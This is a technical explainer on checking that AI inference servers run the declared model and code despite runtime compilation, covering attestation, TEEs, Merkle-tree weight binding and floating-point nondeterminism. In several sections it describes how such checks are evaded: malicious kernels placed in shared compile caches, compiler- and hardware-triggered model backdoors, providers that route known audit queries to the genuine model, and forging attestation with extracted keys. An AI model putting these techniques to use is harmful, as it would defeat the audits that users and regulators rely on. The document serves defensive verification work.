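# Checking AI inference software for tampering when it legitimately changes at runtime

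## What is being checked, and which changes are legitimate?

Inference verification means establishing that an AI model's answers came from the model and software that its provider claims to run. Most people who use a large model do not run it themselves, and even models whose weights anyone may download can be too big for them to run. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official guide for one such model, Kimi K2, gives 16 data-centre GPUs as the smallest deployment for its 8-bit weights and a long context. Users therefore send text to a provider and get back text and a model name that they have to take on trust. A verifier, who may be the user, an auditor or a regulator, wants evidence that the provider's claim is true.

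A verifier usually checks ordinary software by comparing a fingerprint of the program file with that of an approved copy. This works poorly for AI inference because the serving stack (all the software between a request and the model's answer) generates some of its own machine code at startup, sometimes generates more while running, and switches between versions of that code to suit the hardware and load. Two untampered servers with the same model can therefore execute different instructions. A fixed fingerprint of the running code would wrongly flag one of them, while a fingerprint that left out the generated code would let an attacker change that code undetected.

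Wu and colleagues specify what the provider claims in five items: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the decoding and serving parameters, and the behaviour of the interface, such as the format of tool calls. The specification in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is similar and adds the seed of the random number generator. Neither list includes kernels, memory layouts or compiler versions. The claim fixes what the server should compute but leaves a good deal of freedom in how to compute it, and legitimate changes stay within that freedom.

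### From the weight file to the output token

In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, one worker process per GPU loads the model from a weight file, which holds the billions of numbers that training produced. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* says that the workers split the weights during loading, and also quantise them if the operator has requested it. For example, a model with 405 billion parameters occupies about 810 GB, but when it is split across 16 GPUs, each needs only about 50 GB, so no single GPU holds a copy of the file. A correct fingerprint of the file therefore does not directly verify the numbers in GPU memory, because loading has already transformed them.

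Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time but loses some accuracy. Unlike the other changes below, it alters the model's values on purpose. It is legitimate if, and only if, the provider declares it. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for auditing providers, classes running a model in the 8-bit format FP8 after advertising the 16-bit format BF16 as cheating.

The model's architecture starts out as Python code. *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*, by Govedič, Zou and colleagues, describes how PyTorch's just-in-time compiler, torch.compile, traces that code and extracts a graph of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers). This graph is an intermediate representation, the form in which a compiler holds a model between source code and machine code, and the compiler rewrites it freely. The most common rewrite is kernel fusion, which merges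 kernels (programs that run on the accelerator) so that they don't have to pass intermediate results through memory. Fusing an activation function with the quantisation step after it raised throughput by up to 8 per cent in the vLLM team's tests. The compiler also removes operations that do nothing, such as redundant reshapes.

In constant folding, the compiler computes in advance whatever does not depend on the input. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows it together with fusion in a model of two operators. The original computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0, and the compiled version computes 0.1x + 0.2. A line-by-line comparison of the two programs would find different operations and constants, although the change is legitimate.

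Next the compiler chooses kernels, often by autotuning, which means timing several candidates and keeping the fastest. The candidates may differ in block size (how much of a tensor one group of threads handles) or come from different libraries. In Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, the programmer names a key, such as the input size, and the tuner evaluates the candidates again whenever the key changes. Timings fluctuate, so identical machines may choose different kernels. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in profiling inference. When a recorded operation was replayed on its own, autotuning could select a different kernel from the one in the recording. The researchers had to match kernels by name, accepting partial matches and, failing those, the most frequent kernel.

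Memory layout may also vary freely. NVIDIA's matrix library lets the caller choose the data layout, the algorithm and the compute type. The compute type is the precision of the arithmetic, so it should be declared, as quantisation should. vLLM stores its attention cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far, in scattered pages to avoid wasting memory. It also saves compiled output to a compile cache so that later starts can load it instead of compiling again, and operators can share one cache among many machines.

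When a request comes in, the server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments on which the model operates, and the scheduler decides which requests to process together in the next step. The number of requests in a step affects which code runs. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists a fusion that combines a sum across GPUs with the normalisation after it. This fusion helps only when there are few tokens, so vLLM applies it only then, and by default only on Nvidia's two most recent supported generations. Another fusion, for AMD hardware, switches off above 256 tokens. The same question can therefore run through different kernels depending on how busy the server is. On Amazon's accelerators, AWS Neuron compiles a separate binary for each combination of sequence length and batch size.

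*JITterFlip* (2026) explains that in just-in-time compiled serving, each piece of compiled code carries guards, the recorded conditions under which it is valid. The runtime checks these guards at every execution, then reuses the code, selects another version, compiles a new one, or falls back to a more general path. The driver sends the chosen kernels to the GPU. To save time, the engine may record a sequence of kernel launches and replay it. vLLM needs a separate recording for each batch size.

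The compiled graph ends before the projection that gives every token in the vocabulary a score (its logit) and the sampling that picks one token from those scores. The chosen token becomes text for the user and input for the next step, so a rigged sampler could alter both, and a check confined to the compiled graph would miss it.

### Who might tamper

The host operator owns the physical machine and, unless hardware protection prevents it, controls the operating-system kernel, the driver and the contents of memory. One example is a cloud company that rents GPUs to a model provider. It could replace a GPU kernel after compilation, alter weights in memory or edit the model's answer before it leaves the machine.

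An insider at the provider has less reach but may not need much. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an employee who plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger) through the training data, then deletes the evidence from the data set. An insider could attack the serving stack in a similar way. vLLM accepts extra graph-rewriting passes through its configuration, which, according to Govedič and colleagues, lets users substitute kernels without modifying vLLM's source code. This is convenient for engineers, but an insider could use it to insert a malicious kernel while every source file kept its approved fingerprint. A single poisoned entry in a shared compile cache would reach every machine that loads it.

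Software suppliers could alter a compiler, a library, a driver or the model itself before the provider installs it. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who manipulates a model through the supply chain, as its provider, or by uploading it to a public platform. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies a model that behaves well until an official, unmodified compiler optimises it. Both attacks exploit rounding, and all the serving software involved would pass a fingerprint check.

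Much of the auditing literature concerns a fourth actor, the provider who cuts costs. In the threat model of *One Token Is Enough* (2026), this provider controls the whole serving stack and may serve the declared model, a degraded variant, a cheaper model, or a mixture of these. *NanoZK* (2026) adds the case of a provider who returns a fixed answer regardless of the input. A careful provider who cheats also tries to identify the auditor. Wu and colleagues note that if the audit questions are public, the provider can use a simple lookup to send them to the genuine model and all other traffic to the substitute.

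*IMMACULATE* excludes attacks that would raise the provider's computing costs, and this assumption about motive matters a lot. A provider that cheats to save a meaningful amount of money has to degrade a sizeable share of its traffic, which random spot checks will probably detect. A saboteur might want to change only one answer in a million and be willing to pay for it, so evidence that a method catches cost-cutters is only weak evidence that it would catch saboteurs.

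Some deviations involve no attacker. *Ventor-QTest* describes five classes of provider, the mildest of which is an honest vendor that uses the right weights but a different engine, tokeniser or set of kernels. The paper stresses that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone intended the change. A check of this kind can therefore find departures from the specification, but determining whether one amounts to tampering takes further evidence.

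### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

The fingerprints mentioned so far are cryptographic hashes. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one, a property called collision resistance. Matching hashes are therefore near-conclusive evidence that two files are identical. But because changing even one bit of a file gives an unrelated hash, differing hashes don't show how much the files differ or in what way, so they can't distinguish a harmless recompilation from a backdoor.

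The holder of a private key computes a digital signature over a file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file, but the file may still be bad. In attestation, hardware signs the hashes it has recorded (the measurements), and the verifier compares them with the hashes it expects from approved software (the reference values).

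A Merkle tree lets a verifier check part of a very large dataset, such as one slice of an 810 GB weight file, without reading the rest. To build the tree, software splits the data into blocks, hashes each block, and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Proving that a block belongs under a known root requires only the block and one neighbouring hash per level, or 20 hashes for about a million blocks.

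### Why honest changes alter results

Generated code varies a lot, but hashing the outputs instead is also unreliable. Harmless changes to the code often change the outputs, because computers round numbers.

A 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24 significant binary digits. Near 100,000,000 the representable numbers lie 8 apart. Now add three numbers in two different orders:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

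100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should give −99,999,999, which this format cannot represent. The result is rounded to the nearest number it can represent, −100,000,000, and the 1 is lost. Both lines follow the rules of the arithmetic exactly. Wider formats reduce the effect but do not remove it. Iakymchuk, Graillat and Defour give a 64-bit version of the same sum, using −1, 1 and 2⁻⁵³, in *Hierarchical approach for deriving a reproducible unblocked LU factorization*.

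Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of long sums that a GPU divides among many threads. Block size, memory layout and fusion can all change how the terms are grouped, so NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may give different bits if the leading dimension (the spacing of rows or columns in memory), the GPU architecture or the number of threads differs. Software updates can also change the bits. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes the matrix library's documentation of the time, which guaranteed identical bits only on matching hardware and within one toolkit version.

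Möller and colleagues computed the square of the Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all entries, for a 100 by 100 matrix with every entry equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905. The first result is one step below 1 and the second is sixteen, where a step is the gap between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1. Both chips worked correctly, but the software had selected a different matrix kernel for each, and the kernels grouped the sum differently.

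An error in the seventh decimal place seldom matters to a reader, but it can change which token is chosen when two candidates have almost the same score. Each token is an input to the next step, so the rest of the answer may change too. Möller and colleagues conclude that a trained model corresponds to a family of very similar functions, which differ with the hardware.

### Four meanings of "the same program"

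We therefore need to define "the same program" before we can check for it. M(x) denotes the scores that the approved program gives for input x, and C(x) denotes the scores that the running program gives.

The strictest definition is bitwise equality, meaning that C(x) and M(x) consist of the same bits for every x. Default compilation does not meet this definition. Chen and colleagues ran three compilers on three image classifiers, on a CPU and on a GPU, and in all 18 combinations the largest deviation over 100 inputs was between about 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. The models were small by current standards, but the deviations were caused by reordered sums, which also occur in large language models.

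Equality over the reals means that the two programs would agree if arithmetic had no rounding. Fusion, constant folding and regrouped sums can all satisfy it, but quantisation generally does not. Of the four definitions, it is the closest to what a compiler engineer means by a correct optimisation, and one can prove it by algebra. However, it does not guarantee anything about the computed results. The two sums above are equal over the reals, but with rounding one gives 1 and the other gives 0.

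A third definition accepts differences up to a tolerance τ, requiring |C(x) − M(x)| ≤ τ for every score. Engineers test numerical software the same way. Someone has to choose τ, normally by measuring how much the scores of untampered systems differ, and an attacker who keeps every difference within τ passes the check.

The last definition compares only the final decision, which is the highest-scoring label for a classifier and the next token for a language model (with the same random seed if sampling is random). Chen and colleagues distinguish agreement on all possible inputs, which nobody can test exhaustively, from agreement on a finite sample. All 18 of their combinations passed on the sample of 100 inputs, but that is weak evidence about an input that an adversary has picked because its top two scores nearly tie.

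Meeting one of these definitions does not guarantee meeting another. Keeping scores within a tolerance τ guarantees the same decision only if the best score leads the runner-up by more than 2τ, since the error may lower the best score by τ and raise the runner-up by τ. Matching decisions can also hide a real change. With minor misconfigurations, Karvonen and colleagues often saw more than 95 per cent of tokens exactly match those from the trusted configuration.

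### False alarms and misses

A check can fail by flagging an honest provider (a false alarm) or by passing a dishonest one (a miss). A fixed hash of the running code produces almost no misses for the code it covers, but it raises a false alarm whenever an honest recompilation changes a byte.

Karvonen and colleagues treat numerical checking as a hypothesis test. The verifier scores how far a batch of output departs from that of a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the model and software, and flags the batch if the score exceeds a threshold set using honest runs. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The paper reports results at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, a verifier that checks 10,000 batches a day, ten of them bad, would raise about 100 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all ten bad batches, only about one alarm in eleven would be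 real.

The rate also depends on which configurations the verifier counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues varied the GPU type, the division of work among GPUs and the serving engine, while keeping the declared weights and precision. For one of their three models, the version running on Hugging Face's software differed from the vLLM reference about as much as a version with an FP8-quantised attention cache, which they had included as a misconfiguration. Counting the Hugging Face version as honest would have widened the accepted noise enough to hide undeclared quantisation, so they left it out of the main analysis. They write that it is up to the end user whether such a difference is acceptable.

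## What does attestation at start-up prove?

Attestation at start-up checks the software before it answers any requests. The hardware hashes the software as the machine starts and signs the hashes for a remote verifier. The software images are ordinary files, so the hashes have to match exactly. The verifier doesn't have to decide how much rounding difference to accept, as it would if it compared a model's outputs with a reference. The weakness is that a serving stack keeps loading data and generating machine code long after the hardware has taken these measurements.

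### From power-on to key release

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everyone else with access to the machine, including its administrator. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes two main forms. Intel's older SGX protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and runs ordinary software, so AI services can run in it without being rewritten. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that no software can read. The host operator still schedules the virtual machine and supplies its disk and network, but sees only ciphertext when reading the virtual machine's memory.

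A remote customer needs evidence that this protection is on and that the right software is running behind it. Attestation provides this evidence in five steps.

The first is the launch measurement. As the machine boots, it hashes each stage of software before that stage runs and folds the hash into a special register:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ hash of the next component)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend such a register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious component cannot erase the record of its own loading. On TDX, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register holds the measurement of the firmware and other registers hold those of the rest of the boot chain.

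Next, the hardware signs a report of these registers. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes the procedure on TDX. The virtual machine requests a report from a trusted Intel module on the host, then passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small protected program outside the virtual machine, which signs it with an attestation key. The signed report is called a quote. A verifier normally has the machine include a nonce (a fresh random number) in the quote so that an attacker can't replay an old quote.

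The third step is to check the certificate chain, because a signature from an unknown key proves nothing. The attestation key is certified by another key, which Intel has certified for that particular processor. The verifier follows the signatures up to Intel's root certificate and checks that Intel has not revoked any certificate in the chain.

The verifier then compares the measurements in the quote with its reference values. Only this step checks which software the machine booted. The earlier steps establish that a genuine processor produced the measurements, and they would also succeed for a machine that had booted malware.

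The last step makes access to encrypted data depend on the result. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the model provider distributes encrypted weights, and a key-release authority holds the decryption keys and a list of approved measurements. The authority sends a key only to a machine whose evidence matches the list, so a host operator who boots altered software cannot decrypt the weights. This protects the model provider from the host operator, but it doesn't protect a customer who suspects the model provider, because the provider writes the list. That customer has to check the quote independently or rely on someone who does. Services built for such customers put a public key in the attested evidence. The customer's device encrypts its request to that key, so only the attested machine can read it.

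### The GPU's own report

The processor's quote does not cover the GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with the H100 generation but published few details about it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the mode works by intercepting traffic between the driver and the hardware and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents.

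Each GPU has a secret identity key fused into its chip at the factory. When the GPU boots, it combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different attestation key. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplies a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

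The signed report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. NVIDIA publishes a Reference Integrity Manifest for each version, which is a signed file of the expected hashes. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures and compares every record with the values they allow. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state and start work.

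Even at this low level, a legitimate change can cause a false alarm. According to an NVIDIA advisory, some H100-generation GPUs failed attestation after NVIDIA's diagnostics repaired them by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel. The repair altered the hardware's measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 did not recognise the repaired state as valid.

The attestation report does not cover the kernels that carry out the model's arithmetic. The verifier reads the report before the GPU accepts any work, and the manifests list values for a driver or firmware release, so they cannot include a kernel that a customer's compiler has not yet generated. Gu and colleagues describe how kernels reach the GPU later. The virtual machine encrypts them and places them in memory that the host can also access. A copy engine on the GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them, and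 decrypts them into protected GPU memory. A counter that advances with every transfer prevents the host from replacing a new message with an old one.

If this channel works as intended, the GPU runs exactly the kernels that the virtual machine sent. Whether those were the right kernels depends on the software in the virtual machine that compiled or selected them. A verifier therefore can't establish this from GPU attestation alone, and adding the CPU side's launch measurement still leaves a gap, because it covers the compiler but not the compiler's later output.

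The channel also has some gaps. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but not the queue pointers, which a malicious host could change. The host might then reorder, repeat or drop commands, though it could not forge one. The researchers could not reach a conclusion about the path that ordinary GPU programs use because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

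### Binding weights that load later

Model weights raise a similar timing problem, because the server reads them from disk after the measured boot. They are easier to handle than generated code because their correct contents are known in advance. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, has published a method called Modelwrap, in which the launch measurement includes a commitment to the weights and measured software enforces that commitment.

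Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of a model from the public repository Hugging Face and reproducibly packs the files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. Tinfoil then writes the tree's 32-byte root hash into the kernel command line, which contains settings that the operating-system kernel receives when it boots. The hardware measures that line, so two machines that boot with different root hashes produce different attestation reports.

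Linux enforces this with dm-verity, a component that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect altered system files. Whenever the serving engine reads part of the weight file, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it, and follows the tree up to the root. If the result differs from the root hash on the command line, the read fails with an error and the engine never receives the data. The engine needs no modification. Because dm-verity checks each block as the engine reads it, it detects altered data even if the host swaps in a bad disk after the server has verified a good one. A scheme that only checked a signature on the file beforehand would miss that swap.

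The hashes add about 0.8 per cent to storage, because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte hash and the upper levels of the tree add very little. Packing happens once per model and took Tinfoil 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554 GB of Kimi K2. The larger overhead is at server start-up, where loading took about 80 per cent longer with fast solid-state disks and nothing already in memory. Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to reduce this delay. Inference then runs at full speed, because dm-verity does nothing once the weights have been read from disk.

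The root hash establishes only what came off the disk. No hash covers the weights once the serving engine has split or quantised them and copied them into GPU memory. A verifier has to infer what is in GPU memory from knowing that the engine received the right file and that the measured image contains an engine that handles the file properly. Tinfoil writes that a matching root hash shows the enclave is running exactly those weights, which is a fair inference as long as nobody subverts the engine after it starts.

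Modelwrap also works with private weights. Customers can then use the root hash to check that the model has not changed since their last visit. They cannot recompute the hash without the weights, so they cannot tell from it whether the model was good to begin with.

### Publishing every release

A provider that sends reference values privately to each customer could give one customer a value for a doctored build. Apple addresses this risk in *Private Cloud Compute*, which runs the larger models behind features on iPhones and Macs, by promising to record the measurements of all the service's code in a public append-only log. Apple cannot remove an entry from this log without detection. It also promises to publish the matching software images for outside researchers to inspect.

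Before sending a request, the user's device obtains attestations from a set of servers and compares their measurements with the log. It encrypts the request's key only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. The load balancers between the device and the servers never hold a key that can decrypt the request. To target one person with a special build, Apple or an intruder at Apple would have to put that build in the log, where anyone could notice it.

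Apple also forbids code that appears after launch. A server can run only programs on a list that Apple has signed, and its security chip loads the list so that nobody can change it while the server is running. The same mechanism blocks just-in-time compilation and the loading of additional software, and the servers have no remote shell. The launch measurement therefore stays accurate for as long as the server runs, which is not true of the other designs in this section. Apple could do this because it makes the chips, the operating system and the machine-learning software, and it wrote a new serving stack for the purpose. A vLLM operator who adopted the same rule would have to do without runtime compilation or find a way to finish all of it before release.

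Logging a release makes it visible but doesn't ensure that it is trustworthy. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging its measurement or when the relevant software update becomes available, whichever is sooner, so devices may trust a build for some time before outsiders can examine it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for a similar service on commodity hardware, raises two further objections. The first is that outsiders can inspect Apple's images but cannot rebuild them fully from source. The second is that Apple both operates the service and certifies the hardware, so users who distrust Apple as an operator still have to trust it as the root of the evidence. *OpenPcc* uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware so that companies other than the service provider vouch for the machine. Users then have to trust more companies, but they no longer have to trust the service provider.

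### Approved software can still misbehave

Gloria Z distinguishes the integrity of a deployment, meaning that the approved software is running unaltered, from the correctness of that software. Attestation addresses only integrity. If an insider added a malicious graph-rewriting pass to the serving engine's configuration before anyone computed the reference value, every machine would measure the malicious configuration correctly, the hashes would match, and the key-release authority would release the keys. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes malicious workload images from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service.

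Vulnerable code matters because a launch measurement only records the machine's state at boot. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving engine an hour later can change its memory, and a new quote will contain the same boot measurements as before. An attacker may not need a bug. Schambach and colleagues point out that many companies manage their confidential virtual machines with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. A cluster administrator can use its standard command for opening a session in a running container to act as the root user inside the protected machine. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the machine.

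EnclaveX measures the AI application separately and releases secrets only to that application, so an administrator who opens a session does not receive its keys. It also disables the operating system's facilities for dumping memory. A module in the guest's kernel measures the application, and the launch measurement covers that module. TDX offers a similar option in hardware. According to Google Cloud, users can extend one of its runtime registers with measurements of their own software. Such a register can record code that the stack produces after launch, provided that the software making the entries does so accurately.

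### Extracting the attestation keys

The certificate chain is convincing only if the signing keys have never left the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that extracts these keys. It uses an interposer, a circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe the traffic between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around 170,000 dollars, but the researchers built theirs for less than 1,000 dollars using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

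All the traffic they saw was encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. The researchers used this against the elliptic-curve signatures that attestation relies on. To sign a message with hash z, the processor picks a secret one-time number k and publishes two numbers, r, which it derives from k, and

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the equation to obtain the key:

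d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

To compute r, the signing program works through k a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose which table entry to read. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the table entries produce. They then recovered k piece by piece by matching each read during a signing operation against the dictionary, and needed only one signature to do so.

The researchers took the key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign quotes for any software on any computer, even one without a TEE. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Verification services collect the CPU and GPU evidence separately, as Intel describes for its own service, so the link between the two depends on honest software in the virtual machine. An attacker with the key can forge a quote showing that such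 software is running. In one demonstration, the researchers hosted an interface to a language model that passed NVIDIA's attestation while its workload ran without any protection.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a host operator has both. Intel and AMD nevertheless decline to treat it as a flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement says that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and its Xeon 6 processors, but that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers notified NVIDIA in June 2025, and that NVIDIA acknowledged the issue and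 was preparing a statement.

Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption on existing processors. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to Intel's decision to protect more memory on servers. Intel's earlier design for PCs had stronger encryption but protected only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that strength in the server version to protect a terabyte.

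The practical defence is to establish where the hardware is. If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can fool it with one in their physical possession. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only specific processors that it knows are in secure buildings, or by asking a cloud company to confirm that a machine is in one of its data centres. Rezabek et al. (2026) note that Microsoft and Google already provide partial signals of this kind. Checking location works against outsiders, but it is circular against the host operator, because the verifier then relies on the operator's physical security and its claims about location.

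Some attacks do not require physical access. In 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that exploits how the processor sets up memory routing during boot. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and write a protected virtual machine's memory and to forge attestation reports. The researchers reported a success rate of 100 per cent.

### What confidential mode costs

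*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares models running with confidential mode on and off on the same server, which had eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing low overhead, but they report the bad results along with the good ones.

| Workload | Loss of throughput |
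|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with recorded kernel launches and patched software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | about 3% |
| Inference with standard, untuned software | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, arithmetic on the GPU runs almost as fast as it does otherwise. The slowdown comes from sending data or commands over an encrypted link. Launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 without it, and generating a single token can require well over a hundred launches. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence of launches once and replayed it as a unit, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. Using several GPUs adds a second slowdown, which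 grows with the share of time they spend exchanging data.

Older hardware and other set-ups have shown larger losses. Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 63 per cent on an H200, the generation before Blackwell, when it processed one request at a time, and 35 per cent when it processed 64 at a time. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of attestation itself. *OpenPcc* puts it at a few milliseconds per request on an H100 if the service reuses each verified result for a while.

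Confidential mode also affects which kernels run. Asad and Grunseid found that it blocks a feature for sending data to several GPUs at once, so a different implementation replaces a fused kernel that depends on the feature. It also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers, to stop attackers from learning secrets through timing, so an autotuner can no longer rely on its measurements when choosing between kernels. A server may therefore select different kernels, and round differently, once its operator turns on confidential mode. A verifier whose reference implementation runs outside confidential mode should allow for this before treating a small numerical difference as suspicious.

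## How can code produced after start-up be checked?

A launch measurement covers the compiler but not the kernels it produces later. To check those kernels, a verifier first has to know where they came from. Often the server has loaded them from a file saved by another machine instead of compiling them itself.

### Where new code enters a running service

The main source of code produced after start-up is torch.compile. Govedič and colleagues write that vLLM's compile cache holds the rewritten graphs and the Triton kernels. According to vLLM's documentation, the engine chooses a directory for them based on all the available factors, so an operator can copy the whole cache to another deployment.

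Compilation is slow, so operators have good reason to share these caches. SGLang, another serving engine, recommends that operators with many machines run the model once and copy the resulting cache to the others. At Replicate, a model-hosting company, containers look for cached output when they start and update the cache if needed when they shut down. Without safeguards, a compromised container could therefore leave a malicious kernel in the cache for the next container to load.

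PyTorch offers a portable cache of compiled code, Mega-Cache, which an operator can keep in a database and fetch on a different machine. When it loads the cache, PyTorch checks that the PyTorch and Triton versions match and, for Nvidia hardware, that the GPU is the same. These compatibility checks would reject a stale entry, but they would accept a malicious kernel built with the right versions for the right GPU. To authenticate an entry, the server would have to check something like a signature over its contents.

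NVIDIA's TensorRT compiles all or part of a model into an engine, a program tuned for one kind of GPU. PyTorch's *Engine Caching* says that this can take minutes to hours for a large model, so PyTorch's TensorRT integration saves the engines. It hashes each part of the model's graph and looks for an engine stored under that hash. The hash covers only the architecture, with the weights set to zero, so two fine-tuned versions of one model would share a hash. It includes none of the engine's own bytes, so it is not a fingerprint of the engine.

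The driver may translate the code again. Nvidia GPU code normally passes through PTX, a documented assembly language for an idealised GPU, before it becomes machine code for a particular chip. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring GPU programs, explains that this last translation can happen ahead of time or when the CPU launches the kernel. It adds that the GPU runtime does not check that it sends the intended kernel. A verifier who approves a kernel as PTX therefore relies on the driver for the final translation, and a driver update may turn the same PTX into different machine code.

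CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of kernel launches and contain no new instructions. They fix which kernels run and in what order, and Govedič and colleagues note that the graphs need their inputs at fixed memory addresses. A replay uses whatever data is at those addresses at the time, so a hash of the recording doesn't cover the data. A monitor that intercepts ordinary launches also has to inspect the recording when the server makes it, because the server later submits the whole sequence as one unit.

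### Four policies

An operator can deal with late-arriving code in four ways.

| Policy | What the verifier has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid runtime code and ship prebuilt kernels | The build system, and whatever blocks new code | A separate build for each GPU type and configuration |
| Allow only signed programs | The signer and its review process | A delay before any new kernel can run |
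| Measure the compiler and its inputs, and trust the output | That the compiler is correct and reads nothing unmeasured | Slow starts, if the server has to give up its caches |
| Log a hash of each kernel before it runs | The software that writes the log | Finding out whether each hash is acceptable |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute forbids code generated at runtime. A vLLM operator can partly do the same by switching off torch.compile with a start-up option, but this loses some speed, and the driver might still translate PTX. To keep more of the speed, the operator can instead run the model once on each type of GPU and put the resulting cache of compiled kernels in the read-only disk image that the launch measurement covers, so that they are ordinary files with known hashes.

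*Neverland* (Yitbarek and Austin, 2019) proposes hardware that enforces a similar rule for operating-system kernels. After boot, the processor blocks any attempt to overwrite the kernel's code, or to run privileged code from anywhere else, until the next reboot. In their emulated processor, this took tens of milliseconds at boot and caused no slowdown afterwards. Nvidia's GPUs have no comparable protection. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that GPU memory lacks the permission bit that marks data as non-executable on a CPU, so the GPU can run whatever a program has written into a data buffer. A ban on new GPU kernels therefore depends on software, and an attacker who exploits a bug in an approved GPU kernel might get around it.

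### A small loader that accepts only signed programs

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design built around a "model loader and invoker", a small program inside a trusted execution environment. The program decrypts the weights and the user's input, loads the model, runs it and returns the output. It isn't specific to any one model, so operators can use it for many models and should rarely need to change it.

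Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains how the company was turning this into a working system. Most of the inference server stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it frequently. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the inference server as a "virtual accelerator". It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure continuous integration server, which builds and tests code changes. The signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. The loader receives the decryption keys only if its boot measurement is correct.

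With this arrangement, a verifier needs a reference value only for the loader and its boot software, so engineers can add a kernel without changing that value. But a kernel that the inference server compiled itself would have no signature, so the operator has to move compilation and tuning to the build system.

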